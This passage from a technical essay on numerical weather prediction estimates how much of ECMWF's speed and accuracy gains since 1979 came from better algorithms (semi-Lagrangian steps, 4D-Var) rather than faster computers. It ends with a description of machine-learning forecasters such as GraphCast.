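The fastest waves in most global models are gravity waves, which arise when gravity pulls displaced air back towards its original level. Cats (2008), in *24 More Years of Numerical Weather Prediction*, put their speed at about 300 m/s, which limits a model with 60 km spacing to steps of 200 seconds. At 340 m/s, the speed of sound near the ground, the limit is 176 seconds. A ten-day forecast takes roughly 4,300 to 4,900 steps at these limits. The weather systems on such a grid change over about an hour, so accuracy alone would allow much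 longer steps. More elaborate explicit schemes allow steps up to 2.8 times as long, but they need more computation per step and damp the waves.

### The elliptic equation inside each step

The waves come from two linked effects. Differences in pressure make air spread out or converge, and converging air changes the pressure. A semi-implicit scheme uses the average of the old and new values for both effects and keeps everything else explicit. Substituting one equation into the other then leaves a single equation for the divergence D, the rate at which air spreads out. For one layer of air it reads

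D − (cΔt/2)² ∇²D = known terms

where ∇² measures how a value differs from the average around it, as in Poisson's equation. This is a Helmholtz equation. It is elliptic, and the model has to solve it at every step.

In return, the gravity waves no longer limit the time step. The next fastest motion is the wind, at up to about 100 m/s, which limits the step to 10 minutes on the 60 km grid. Cats estimated that the scheme cuts the computation by a factor of three, because the solve adds negligible arithmetic. ECMWF's researchers published their version in 1978, before the first operational forecast, so this saving doesn't count towards the gains since 1979.

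The solve is cheap because ECMWF's model has been spectral since 1983. A spectral model describes each field as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. For a pattern with wavenumber n on a sphere of radius a, ∇² simply multiplies the pattern by −n(n+1)/a², so the solution is one division per wave:

D = known terms / (1 + (cΔt/2)² n(n+1)/a²)

In the full model, the layers of the atmosphere affect one another, so each wave has its own small system of equations with one unknown per layer (Diamantakis, 2026, *The semi-Lagrangian semi-implicit time stepping scheme in the ECMWF model IFS*, ECMWF lecture). Fourier methods for Poisson's equation on a box also solve for each wave separately.

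### Multigrid at the Met Office

The UK Met Office's model can't use this shortcut because it works on a grid. Unlike ECMWF's operational model, it also keeps the vertical accelerations of the air, so its Helmholtz equation is three-dimensional. Cats warned that solving such an equation could take so long that explicit schemes might be competitive even on a single processor.

Multigrid, which removes errors of each wavelength on a grid of matching coarseness, suits this equation better than Poisson's equation. The term D, which Poisson's equation lacks, makes the influence of a disturbance decay over a distance of about cΔt/2. That distance is about 40 km, or four grid spacings, for a 10 km grid and a four-minute step. Errors much longer than that shrink quickly without coarser grids, so three or four levels are enough. The solver can therefore leave out the nearly empty coarse grids that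 slow Poisson solvers on large parallel machines. LFRic, the Met Office's newer model, uses multigrid in this way.

This is the only place where the solver gains in Keyes's chart apply directly to weather forecasting. They matter less here than for Poisson's equation because a disturbance reaches only a few grid points, so simple sweeps can settle it without thousands of rounds.

### Following the air

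A model that stays at fixed points and computes how much air flows past them is called Eulerian, and the wind limits its time step. A semi-Lagrangian model removes this limit by asking where the air at each grid point came from. At every step it does the following:

1. Trace the wind backwards from each grid point to estimate the departure point, where that air was one step earlier.
2. Repeat the estimate two or three times with the wind found along the path.
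3. Interpolate temperature, moisture and the other fields at the departure point from the surrounding grid points.
4. Carry those values forward to the grid point and add the effects of pressure, heating and so on.

The method remains stable as long as the paths of neighbouring air parcels don't cross within a step, which is a much looser condition than the wind limit. Cats estimated the extra computation at about 20% per step. Most of the extra work is interpolation. Full cubic interpolation uses 64 surrounding points, and ECMWF uses a version with 32. The model can reuse the interpolation weights for every field that the air carries, so the method becomes more attractive as models add more kinds of cloud and chemicals.

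Longer time steps are useful only if they don't make the forecast worse. Harold Ritchie, a Canadian researcher who helped develop ECMWF's scheme, tested this by rotating a smooth hill-shaped pattern around the globe for 20 days, after which it should be unchanged. Machenhauer (1994) reproduced the results in *MPI Workshop on Semi-Lagrangian Methods*. The errors below are percentages of the pattern's total.

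| Width of the pattern | Eulerian, 1.5-hour steps | Semi-Lagrangian, 6-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 km | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 2,500 km | 48% | 15% |

With steps four times as long, the semi-Lagrangian model was as accurate on the largest pattern and about three times as accurate on the smaller ones. However, each interpolation slightly blurs the smallest features, and the method doesn't conserve the total mass of air exactly. Forecasters at the 1992 workshop thought this mattered little over ten days, but climate modellers were more worried.

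### The 1991 upgrade

André Robert, a Canadian meteorologist, showed the advantage of combining semi-Lagrangian and semi-implicit steps in the early 1980s, using simplified single-layer fluid models. ECMWF adopted the combination in September 1991, when it wanted to double its model's horizontal resolution and raise the number of vertical levels from 19 to 31. That upgrade needed at least 12 times as much computing, according to Diamantakis, but ECMWF had money for four times as much. The new model was six times faster at the same resolution, which more than made up the difference.

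The sixfold gain had several sources. The new model had a grid spacing of 62 km and a time step of 15 minutes, five times as long as an Eulerian model would have needed, according to Machenhauer. Allowing for the extra work per step, the net gain was about fourfold. This agrees with Cats's figure, since 5 / 1.2 is 4.2.

An Eulerian step of three minutes is much shorter than the simple limit of 10 minutes because a spectral model has a stricter limit. For the usual scheme, that limit is half the shortest wavelength divided by π times the wind speed. The model's shortest half-wavelength was 94 km, which gives a limit of five minutes at 100 m/s. A margin for stronger winds probably explains the remaining difference. Comparing 10 minutes with 15 therefore understates how much the semi-Lagrangian method gained in practice.

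ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Part III* (2003) attributes a further 25% to a reduced grid. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, the points crowd together near the poles, where the lines of longitude meet. The reduced grid has 640 points around the equator but fewer on each row towards the poles, which cuts the total by about a third. Faster transforms and a reorganised program provided the rest of the speedup. The separate gains multiply to roughly the sixfold total. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined saving.

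The sixfold gain is for the whole upgrade, and part of it did not require the semi-Lagrangian method. Simmons, Temperton and colleagues (1995), in *Implementation of the Semi-Lagrangian Method in a High-Resolution Version*, first rewrote the equations of the old Eulerian model, which made that model considerably more efficient. The fairest figure for the new time-stepping method alone is therefore a fourfold gain.

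### Transforms and grids

Cats's rule of thumb is that a grid-point model needs about twice as many points as a spectral model needs waves for the same accuracy. But a spectral model still has to compute clouds, heating and the movement of air on a grid, so it converts every field from waves to grid points and back at every time step.

The conversion uses the fast Fourier transform around each circle of latitude and a Legendre transform from north to south. For N waves, the ordinary Legendre transform takes work proportional to N³, while the number of grid points grows only as N². Doubling the resolution therefore multiplies the Legendre work per step by eight and the rest by four. Many experts expected this to make spectral models impractical at high resolution.

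Fast Legendre transforms reduce the work to roughly N² log² N. At N = 1,279, the resolution that ECMWF reached in 2010, they would do a twelfth of the work if both versions had the same constant factor, which they don't. Nils Wedi and colleagues at ECMWF published a fast version for weather models in 2013. Its gain grows with the size of the grid, like multigrid's, but the whole forecast speeds up much less because the transforms take only part of the running time. CORDIS's *Boosted computing increases European weather forecasting accuracy* reports that ESCAPE, a European research project, later made the transforms up to 40% more efficient on ordinary processors. If the transforms took a quarter of the running time, that would cut the total by only about 7%.

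According to *Twenty-five years of IFS/ARPEGE* (Pailleux, 2014), ECMWF raised its spectral resolution by 50% in April 1998 by fitting more waves onto the same grid, which the semi-Lagrangian method could do without becoming unstable. The same upgrade introduced a scheme that moves the fields directly from the current step to the next, using values from the previous step only to estimate conditions in between. The earlier scheme went from the previous step to the next, so each update spanned two steps. The new scheme can cover the same interval with half as many updates, which in principle halves the work.

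In the winter of 2015–16 ECMWF adopted a cubic octahedral grid, which has more points for each wave than its older grid. Each row of latitude has four more points than the next row towards the pole. Diamantakis (2025) reported that the model runs up to twice as fast as on the older grid at the same grid spacing, with the full speedup appearing on large numbers of processors. The new grid uses half as many waves at a given spacing, so whether the speedup counts as an algorithmic gain depends on whether "the same resolution" means the same grid spacing or the same number of waves. ECMWF found that the extra points represent small features more accurately, which suggests that the model loses little by using fewer waves.

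The transforms also require every processor to exchange data with many others. Cats predicted that signals travelling at the speed of light would eventually take too long to cross the machine, and that simple explicit models would overtake spectral ones shortly before 2032. This had not happened by April 2026, when ECMWF was still teaching the spectral semi-Lagrangian method as the basis of its operational model. In an earlier test on 4,880 nodes of the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint, the model simulated 69 days of weather per day of computing at a grid spacing of 1.45 km. Operational forecasts need a rate of about 240, which is enough to finish a ten-day forecast in an hour.

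### Single precision and graphics processors

Most scientific programs store each number in 64 bits. Single precision uses 32, which halves the data that a processor has to fetch from memory. Much of a weather model's run time goes to waiting for data from memory, so single precision can make the model run nearly twice as fast, although some calculations still need 64 bits. ECMWF switched its forecasts to single precision in 2021.

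In February 2020, ECMWF estimated that mixed precision, running parts of the model at the same time, overlapping arithmetic with communication, and better processors would together make the program about three times faster by 2021, so the separate saving from each is hard to isolate. It expected no significant further gains from the existing program unless processors improved. At least one of the four items, better processors, is a hardware gain. Single precision isn't clearly an algorithmic gain either, because the model performs the same number of operations on shorter numbers.

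Graphics processors raise the same problem on a larger scale. ECMWF reported that the most computationally demanding parts of its model ran more than 20 times faster on single graphics processors than on ordinary ones, and 24 times faster on more than 11,500 of them. The ESCAPE project reported gains of 10 to 50 times on one node from rewriting code for graphics processors. These factors combine new hardware with the programming needed to use it, and they apply only to parts of the model. Making a part that takes a quarter of the running time 20 times faster speeds up the whole forecast by a factor of only 1.3. For a machine with both kinds of processor, ECMWF's target was a fivefold gain in throughput. The figures for graphics processors count mainly as hardware gains, so the product below leaves them out.

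*ARPEGE* is the French weather service's version of the program it develops jointly with ECMWF. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024) describes a version of ARPEGE that, through a combination of changes, runs about 15 times faster than the climate model it came from, with accurate results. This speedup is larger than all of ECMWF's documented savings since 1979, which suggests that ordinary programs still contain a lot of waste. However, the starting point was a research climate model, which may have had much more waste to remove than a forecast model that has to finish on time every day.

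### ECMWF's computers

Before it had its own supercomputer, ECMWF rented time on a CDC 6600, a 1960s machine that would have taken 12 days to run a ten-day forecast. The Cray-1A, installed in 1978, took about five hours and had a peak speed of 160 million FLOPs per second. ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* compares the Cray-1A with the machine ECMWF has used since 2022, which has about a million processor cores. The table adds figures from *Use of the Fujitsu VPP700 for Weather Forecasting at ECMWF* (Dent, Hoffmann and colleagues, 1997). Its speeds are sustained rates, and those for the Fujitsu and IBM machines are the Cray-1A's rate multiplied by ECMWF's ratios.

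| Machine | Year | Sustained FLOP/s | Grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1978 | 5 × 10⁷ | 208 km |
| Cray X-MP, four processors | 1986 | 3 × 10⁸ | 125 km |
| Cray C90 | early 1990s | 6 × 10⁹ | 62 km |
| Fujitsu VPP700 | 1996 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 62 km |
| IBM Power7 | 2013 | 7 × 10¹³ | 16 km |
| Atos BullSequana | 2022 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 9 km |

The sustained rate rose 28 million-fold from the Cray to the Atos machine, or 24.7 doublings in 44 years. The peak rate rose more, 167 million-fold, because the Cray ran the model at 31% of its peak and the Atos machine runs it at about 5%. The sustained figure is the right one for calculating the algorithmic share, since forecasters can't use FLOPs that the machine never performs.

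This growth in computing power was enough by itself to support the finer grids. According to ECMWF, the grid spacing halved about every eight years. Each halving takes up to 16 times as much computation, or four doublings, and computing power doubled about 4.5 times in the same period. Better methods allowed earlier upgrades and freed computing power for other uses, such as running many forecasts at once.

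The run times allow a rough check on the algorithmic gain. In 1979 a forecast took about 4.5 hours at 40 million FLOP/s, including overheads, which is 6.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. The 1991 model took 75 minutes at nearly 6 billion FLOP/s on the C90, which is 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or about 42 times as many. It had 15.5 times as many grid points. With an unchanged method, the number of time steps would have grown in line with the resolution, and the work would have risen about 52-fold. The new methods therefore appear to have saved only a fifth of the work, rather than five-sixths.

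The likely explanation is that the 1991 model did much more work at each point. Dent and colleagues describe "much improved and more comprehensive" treatments of physical processes, such as clouds and radiation, which a 1979 forecast represented crudely. So total running time can't measure algorithmic progress in weather forecasting. The sixfold figure is better evidence because it compares two methods at the same resolution.

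### The algorithmic share

The savings since 1979 fall into three groups, according to how good the evidence is:

- **Measured on the whole model.** The 1991 upgrade made the model six times faster.
- **Measured, but under favourable conditions.** The cubic octahedral grid made it up to twice as fast.
- **Not measured separately.** Moving to a spectral model in 1983 and to the one-step scheme in 1998 could each have saved up to a factor of two. The 2020 package could have saved up to three, part of it from hardware.

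Multiplying the highest values of all of these gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144. That is almost certainly too high, and it omits only the improvements to the transforms, which probably have a small effect on the whole forecast.

A comparison could also start earlier, from an explicit grid-point model on the CDC 6600. Cats estimated that the semi-implicit, semi-Lagrangian and spectral methods together cut the number of operations by a factor of almost 100. The Cray-1A was about 58 times faster than the CDC 6600, so starting earlier raises the hardware gain to a factor of 1.6 billion.

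| Start and savings included | Algorithmic gain | Hardware gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 model, 1991 upgrade only | 6 | 28 million | 9% |
| 1979 model, with the cubic grid | 12 | 28 million | 13% |
| 1979 model, all savings at their highest | 144 | 28 million | 22% |
| Explicit model, Cats's estimate | 100 | 1.6 billion | 18% |
| Explicit model, all savings at their highest | 1,200 | 1.6 billion | 25% |

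The Cats estimate may be too high. The calculations for clouds, radiation and other physical processes take more than half of each step in a modern model, and they never needed the three-minute limit. If the hundredfold saving applies only to the remaining calculations, the saving for the whole model is at most about 50-fold, and the share falls to 16%.

A plausible range is therefore 10–25%, with the better-documented figures near the low end. This is well below the 40–60% found in optimisation and image recognition, which supports the simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis.

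The nature of the problem may explain the low share just as well. On a cube with n grid points per side, banded elimination takes on the order of n⁷ operations and multigrid takes n³, so the gain grows rapidly with the size of the grid. A weather model's work was already nearly proportional to the number of grid points times the number of steps. Treating the gravity waves implicitly allows steps about three times longer, the ratio of the waves' speed to the wind's, whether the grid spacing is 200 km or 10 km. Longer semi-Lagrangian steps also save a roughly constant factor, because forecasters shorten the step as they refine the grid. Apart from the transforms, weather forecasting offered few gains that grew with the grid, so larger computers did little to increase the value of better algorithms.

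The timing gives some support to the other reading of the hypothesis, in which scarcity means wanting more computing than one has. ECMWF's 1991 upgrade came directly from a shortage. ECMWF wrote in its documentation that, given the computers it expected to have, "major efficiency gains would be necessary". The sustained speed of its machines doubled about every 23 months from 1978 to 1996, every 18 months from 1996 to 2013, and every 25 months from 2013 to 2022. Pailleux described the first part of this century, when hardware grew fastest, as a period of "less intense development" of the model. In 2013, after processor clock speeds had stopped rising, ECMWF started a programme to make its software more efficient, and the cubic grid and single precision followed. However, the 1998 changes came when hardware growth was fast, and three intervals and a handful of upgrades are too few to establish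 a pattern.

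## How much of the gain in forecast accuracy came from computing power

The 10–25% share for ECMWF includes only savings in computation, but forecasters put much of their effort into improving accuracy. Forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast today is roughly as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. A statistical study of American forecasts attributes nearly all such gains to computing power, but experiments that change one factor at a time give a much smaller share.

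### Temperature errors since 1972

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the errors of American temperature forecasts with the computing power of NOAA, the federal agency that forecasts the weather. The average error in three-day forecasts of daily high and low temperatures fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while computing power grew by 48.2% a year. In a linear fit of error against the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about a third of a degree less error. Computing power explained 73–94% of the variation in error, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made.

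Computing power grew 48.2% a year for 45 years, which is 45 × log₁₀(1.482), or about 7.7, factors of ten. At 0.33 °F per factor of ten, that growth accounts for 2.5 °F of the 2.8 °F gain in forecast accuracy. Taken at face value, this leaves 0.3 °F for better algorithms and better observations combined.

The correlation between computing power and forecast errors doesn't show how much of the gain came from computing, because both changed steadily over time. In the same data, the calendar year explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of satellites, would fit the errors almost as well. If computing power explains 94% of the variation in three-day errors, the calendar year alone must explain at least about 85%.

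Thompson and colleagues attribute the gains to computing power together with the "algorithms needed to harness it", which would include the longer time steps that let ECMWF double its resolution in 1991. Their regression has no separate measure of algorithms or observations, so it can't show how much either contributed.

They base their causal claim on experiments rather than on the correlation. For example, NOAA tests whether a computer twice as fast would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours, and it uses the results to justify its funding requests. They add that the owners of these computers would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them unless they were convinced that the computers worked. These are good reasons to believe that more computing improves forecasts, but the size of the effect comes from the regression, in which a doubling of computing power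 corresponds to a gain in accuracy of about 0.1 °F.

In a stricter test in an appendix, Thompson and colleagues removed the shared trend by comparing the change in error from each data point to the next with the change in computing power. The table shows both results.

| Forecast range | Error per tenfold computing, original fit | Variation explained | Error per tenfold computing, changes only | Variation explained |
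|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −0.33 °F | 94% | −0.21 °F | 37% |
| 4 days | −0.35 °F | 90% | −0.09 °F | 4% |
| 5 days | −0.33 °F | 92% | −0.10 °F | 8% |
| 6 days | −0.36 °F | 76% | −0.06 °F | 0% |
| 7 days | −0.30 °F | 73% | −0.17 °F | 3% |

Only the three-day result is statistically significant. If it held for the whole period, computing would account for about 1.6 of the 2.8 degrees, or 58%. For four and five days, the test is precise enough to rule out an immediate effect as large as the one estimated in the original fit. For six and seven days, it is too noisy to be very informative. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test only detects immediate effects, while modellers may need years to make full use of a new computer.

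### Forecasting systems frozen in time

A better way to separate the causes is to keep an old forecasting system running beside the current one. The frozen system still receives new observations, so any improvement in its forecasts must come from the observations or from the weather itself. ECMWF can do this with its reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by running one fixed system over decades of observations. (A later reanalysis, ERA5, became the main training data for machine-learning weather models.)

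*An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) compares the operational forecasts with those from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that uses ECMWF's 2006–07 software on an 80 km grid. It scores six-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. Maps of this height show the large weather systems. The score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the real ones, with 100% for a perfect forecast.

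Between 2001 and early 2013, the operational score in the northern hemisphere rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade, and the frozen system's score rose by about 1.5. Better observations therefore account for roughly a fifth of the gain, and ECMWF's own changes account for the rest. The observations' share is probably somewhat higher, because the frozen software can't use data from kinds of instruments its designers didn't plan for.

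The comparison also explained why the operational score stopped rising at the end of 2009, even though ECMWF kept introducing upgrades that did well in tests, including a finer grid in January 2010. The frozen system's score had jumped in mid-2009 and dropped back in mid-2011, so the weather in between had been unusually easy to predict. Relative to the frozen system, the operational forecasts improved throughout. Such swings in predictability may also be why Thompson and colleagues found so little when they looked only at changes.

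A longer comparison comes from Simmons (2003), in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*. ERA-40, an earlier reanalysis, applied ECMWF's 2001 software to observations going back to 1957, on a 125 km grid with 60 vertical levels. In the northern hemisphere, its forecasts from the 1958 observations were considerably better than the forecasts ECMWF actually issued in 1980. Simmons concluded that better models and data assimilation had contributed more than better observations since 1980. (Data assimilation combines observations with a short forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, from which the next forecast starts.)

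In the southern hemisphere, by contrast, the same software produced poor forecasts around Australia and New Zealand from the observations of the 1950s and 1960s. Forecast quality jumped at the end of 1978, when new satellite instruments, winds derived from geostationary satellites, and many more buoys and aircraft reports became available. In the north, weather balloons already covered the continents well, although the number of balloon soundings in ERA-40 fell from 45,478 for March 1958 to 36,312 for March 1997.

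Forecasting centres also test the value of observations by rerunning the assimilation without one type of data and measuring how much the forecasts deteriorate. Simmons cites such experiments as evidence that satellite data helped the southern hemisphere catch up. In the early 1980s, three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere were only a little better than five-day forecasts for the northern, but by 2003 the two hemispheres were nearly equal at the same range. ERA-40 is in effect a larger version of the same test, because it used one system for years with and without satellites.

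ERA-40 also allows a rare comparison at equal forecast quality. According to Simmons, it was about as skilful as ECMWF's operational system of 1998 or 1999, which used a 62 km grid. ERA-40's grid spacing was twice as large, which leaves a quarter as many columns of air and allows time steps up to twice as long, so the newer software reached the same quality with a quarter to an eighth of the work per level. ECMWF was still adding vertical levels in 1999, which could reduce the saving to a factor of two. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months would have become 2.5 to 4 times faster in the same two or three years. Algorithms may therefore have contributed about half of the gain over this short period, although some of it came from new satellite data.

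### The same model on six grids

The most direct way to use a faster computer is to run a finer grid. In *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, Buizza (2010) ran one version of ECMWF's model at six grid spacings from 210 km to 25 km, every day for three winter months in 2007–08. Each day's six forecasts started from the same estimate of the atmosphere. By Buizza's formula, the finest grid takes about 350 times as much computing as the coarsest.

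The finer grids made a large difference up to about day three, a smaller one around day seven, and none that Buizza could detect later. Buizza also compared the 25 km forecasts with an idealised case in which the model had no errors except those the experiment simulated. The idealised forecasts took about 16 days, instead of 15, to become almost as bad as they could get. Buizza concluded that finer grids without other model improvements would bring "only very limited improvements" at long range.

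This doesn't fit well with the regression on American temperatures, where a tenfold increase in computing is associated with about the same reduction in error at three days and at seven. If finer grids were the main cause, the effect should shrink at longer ranges. The two studies measure different things, so neither is a direct check on the other, but the pattern suggests that much of the gain at seven days came from something other than the grid.

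Buizza's design probably understates the value of resolution, as Buizza acknowledged. The coarse forecasts started from an estimate of the atmosphere that ECMWF had made with its 25 km model. A centre that could only run a 210 km grid would have started from a worse estimate.

### The model or the starting point?

A forecast can go wrong because it starts from an inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere or because the model is inaccurate. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate the two over 30 years of ECMWF forecasts. They used a standard equation for the growth of the average error E:

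dE/dt = αE − βE² + γ

The first term describes how the atmosphere amplifies small errors in the starting point. The constant γ is the error that the model adds as it runs, and the term with β stops the growth once a forecast is no better than a random guess. Fitting the equation to each year's forecasts estimates how much error came from each source. Källén and Magnusson used ERA-Interim, the frozen system, to estimate the effect of observations.

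They found that model improvements contributed most, that better starting points contributed a lot around 2000, and that observations contributed less. They cautioned that ERA-Interim covers only years with satellites and that they looked only at the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics. Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, later summarised the full study as finding that models and starting points contributed similar amounts. Model improvements here include finer grids, so neither summary isolates the contribution of computing power.

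*Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that splitting forecast error between the starting point and the model can be ambiguous and lead to wrong conclusions. In Buizza's figures, for example, the estimated error in the starting point was about 5 metres (in the 500-hectopascal height), and the forecast error was 10.6 metres after one day and 20.1 after two. If the model adds no error, the growth rate α must be 0.75 per day to match the first day, and the equation then predicts 22.5 metres for the second. If α is 0.43, an older estimate, the model must add about half of the first day's growth, and the prediction for the second day is 19.2 metres. Both predictions are close to 20.1, so these figures don't clearly show whether the starting point accounts for all of the error growth or only about half.

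Swapping models and starting estimates between forecasting centres avoids this problem, much as running old and new solvers on old and new machines does. Magnusson, Chen and colleagues took a model from a NOAA laboratory in Princeton and started it from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere and, separately, from the US weather service's. They compared these forecasts with the two centres' own, using forecasts started every fifth day for a year. Five to seven days ahead, the Princeton model was as accurate as ECMWF's own when it started from ECMWF's estimate. Both were significantly better than the forecasts that started from the American estimate, whichever model produced them.

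ECMWF's lead at this range therefore came mainly from its data assimilation. A finer grid doesn't explain it, because the models had similar grid spacings of 9 and 13 km. The effects of the model and the data assimilation aren't fully separated, since each centre uses its own model to produce its starting conditions. The authors also expected the model to matter more for local conditions such as the temperature near the ground, which Thompson and colleagues studied.

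### Four-dimensional variational assimilation

According to Magnusson and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts improved fastest between 1995 and 2005, when the centre replaced its assimilation method and learned to use satellite data better. The main change was four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which ECMWF introduced in November 1997. *ECMWF's 4D-Var data assimilation system* (Andersson and Thépaut, 2008) describes the variational system as one of the centre's biggest projects ever.

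Every assimilation method starts from the previous forecast, called the background, and corrects it with new observations. The older three-dimensional method made one correction every six hours, as if all the observations from that period applied to a single moment. 4D-Var instead looks for the starting state from which the model's forecast best matches each observation at its actual time. For a single quantity x, such as the temperature at one place, it minimises

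J(x) = (x − b)² / B + Σ (yᵢ − Mᵢ(x))² / R

where b is the background value, yᵢ is the observation at time i, and Mᵢ(x) is the model's forecast for that time when it starts from x. B and R are the typical squared errors of the background and the observations, so the more reliable source gets more weight.

Suppose the background is 10 °C, the model warms the air by one degree over six hours, and a thermometer then reads 13 °C. If B and R are equal, the best starting value is 11 °C, which gives a six-hour forecast of 12 °C, halfway between the original forecast of 11 °C and the reading.

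At the resolution ECMWF used for this step in the early 2000s, each field in x, such as temperature, had about 1.5 million unknowns. To find the minimum, the program has to know how J changes with each of them. Changing one unknown at a time would take a model run for each. 4D-Var finds these slopes with the adjoint equations (Rabier and colleagues, 2000), which work backwards from the mismatches and give all the slopes in a single run. The speedup grows with the number of unknowns, as multigrid's does. But no one would have used the slow method for a real forecast, so the millionfold gain is as hypothetical as the gain over banded elimination on a large grid.

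Even with the adjoint, the program has to run the model forwards and backwards many times to find the minimum. Courtier, Thépaut and Hollingsworth (1994), in *A stategy for operational implementation of 4 D-VAR using an incremental approach*, estimated that 4D-Var needed ten times less computing before any centre could use it in daily forecasting. They proposed an incremental method that does most of the work on a coarse grid:

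1. Run the full model from the background and record how far it misses each observation.
2. Use a simpler model on a coarser grid to find the correction to the starting state that best removes these misses.
3. Add the correction to the full-resolution state and, if necessary, repeat.

ECMWF later compared observations with its 40 km model but searched for the correction with a coarser version, at about 120 km, as Andersson and colleagues described in a conference paper. The coarser version has a tenth as many waves per level and can take longer time steps, so each run needs at most a tenth of the computation.

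The method still needed a large computer. In a review, Lawless credits both the incremental method and growing computing power with making variational assimilation feasible. ECMWF had just moved to the faster Fujitsu VPP700. Even so, by ECMWF's own account, the first version compromised on the length of the time window, the resolution, the number of updates and the treatment of physical processes.

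4D-Var is therefore hard to classify. The incremental method is an algorithmic gain in the usual sense, because it gets nearly the same answer with a tenth of the computing or less. 4D-Var as a whole takes more computing than the method it replaced and produces better forecasts. It counts as an algorithmic gain only if reaching the same accuracy another way, such as with a finer grid, would have taken even more computing.

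### Upgrade by upgrade

ECMWF tests each upgrade against the existing system before introducing it. Simmons listed the ten upgrades between November 1997 and January 2003 that most reduced the error of one-day forecasts, again for the 500-hectopascal height. The table groups them by type, and its percentages are shares of the ten upgrades' combined gain.

| Type of upgrade | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
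|---|---|---|
| Finer horizontal grid (2000) | 0.80 m (15%) | 0.66 m (7%) |
| More levels in the stratosphere (1999) | 0.37 m (7%) | 0.44 m (4%) |
| 4D-Var (1997) and its longer time window (2000) | 0.89 m (17%) | 2.42 m (24%) |
| Direct use of satellite radiances (1999) | 0.22 m (4%) | 0.90 m (9%) |
| Five mixed upgrades | 3.01 m (57%) | 5.46 m (55%) |

Adding up the test results is reasonable here, because Simmons reported that the actual decline in one-day errors matched what the tests had predicted.

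Finer grids and extra levels accounted for 22% of the gain in the north and 11% in the south. The true figures could be higher, because the largest mixed upgrade, in October 1999, combined extra levels near the ground with better error statistics and better treatment of clouds. Counting all of that upgrade's gain as resolution would raise the shares to 50% and 35%. These figures are for one-day forecasts, where a finer grid helps most, so the shares were probably smaller at longer ranges.

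The table also allows a rough comparison of 4D-Var with added computing power. The finer grid introduced in 2000 reduced the spacing from about 62 km to 40 km, which takes two to four times as much computing. In the northern hemisphere, the two 4D-Var upgrades reduced the error slightly more than the finer grid did, and in the southern hemisphere they reduced it nearly four times as much.

More recent forecasts improved without a finer grid. ECMWF's main model has had a 9 km grid since March 2016, and ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* reported that regular software upgrades were still improving forecasts that year. Some of those upgrades may have used more computing power in other ways.

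Methods and observations together therefore supplied at least half of the measured gain in accuracy around 2000, and perhaps close to 90%. This is stronger evidence against the simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis than the savings in running time. But like the percentages in the AI studies, these figures aren't algorithmic shares.

The tests contradict Thompson and colleagues less than they seem to. The regression can't separate the effect of a faster computer from that of the methods that became practical on it, while the tests measure only what each upgrade added to the system at the time. On ECMWF's first machine, the Cray-1A, the forecast alone took about five hours, which left no time for an assimilation method that runs a model dozens of times before the forecast can start.

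## Machine-learning weather models and what they cost to train

Since 2022, researchers have built programs that forecast the weather without solving the equations of the atmosphere. Each uses a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by comparing the network's forecasts with decades of past weather. The best networks now beat ECMWF's physical model on most measures of accuracy, and many produce a forecast in minutes on one chip. This looks like a very large algorithmic gain in a field that already had some of the world's largest computers, so it would count against the simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis. The size of the gain depends on how one accounts for the training and the new chips.

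### One six-hour step, repeated

Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours, given its current state. The program adds the predicted change to the current state and feeds the result back into the network. Twenty of these steps make a five-day forecast, which took 0.8 seconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The training data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather.

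GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, applies the same scheme to a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe the state of the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 points: five quantities near the ground, and six more on each of 37 pressure levels. The network receives the current state and the one from six hours earlier. A step then goes as follows:

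1. Encoding: the network gathers the data from the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes, spread evenly over the globe about 120 km apart.
2. Processing: in each of 16 rounds, every node receives information from the nodes it has links to and updates its own values.
3. Decoding: each grid point gathers the results from the nearest mesh nodes, and the network outputs the change over six hours.
4. Repetition: the program adds the change to the current state and starts again. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

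The mesh used in the second step starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. The designers split every triangle into four, six times. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, so some span about 7,000 km and others only 120 km. The long links do much the same job as multigrid's coarse grids, carrying information around the globe in a few rounds, where links between neighbours alone would need more than a hundred.

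Training adjusted GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and ERA5 for 1979–2017. These forecasts covered one step at first and 12 steps, or three days, by the end, so that the network also learned to limit the errors that build up when it runs on its own output.

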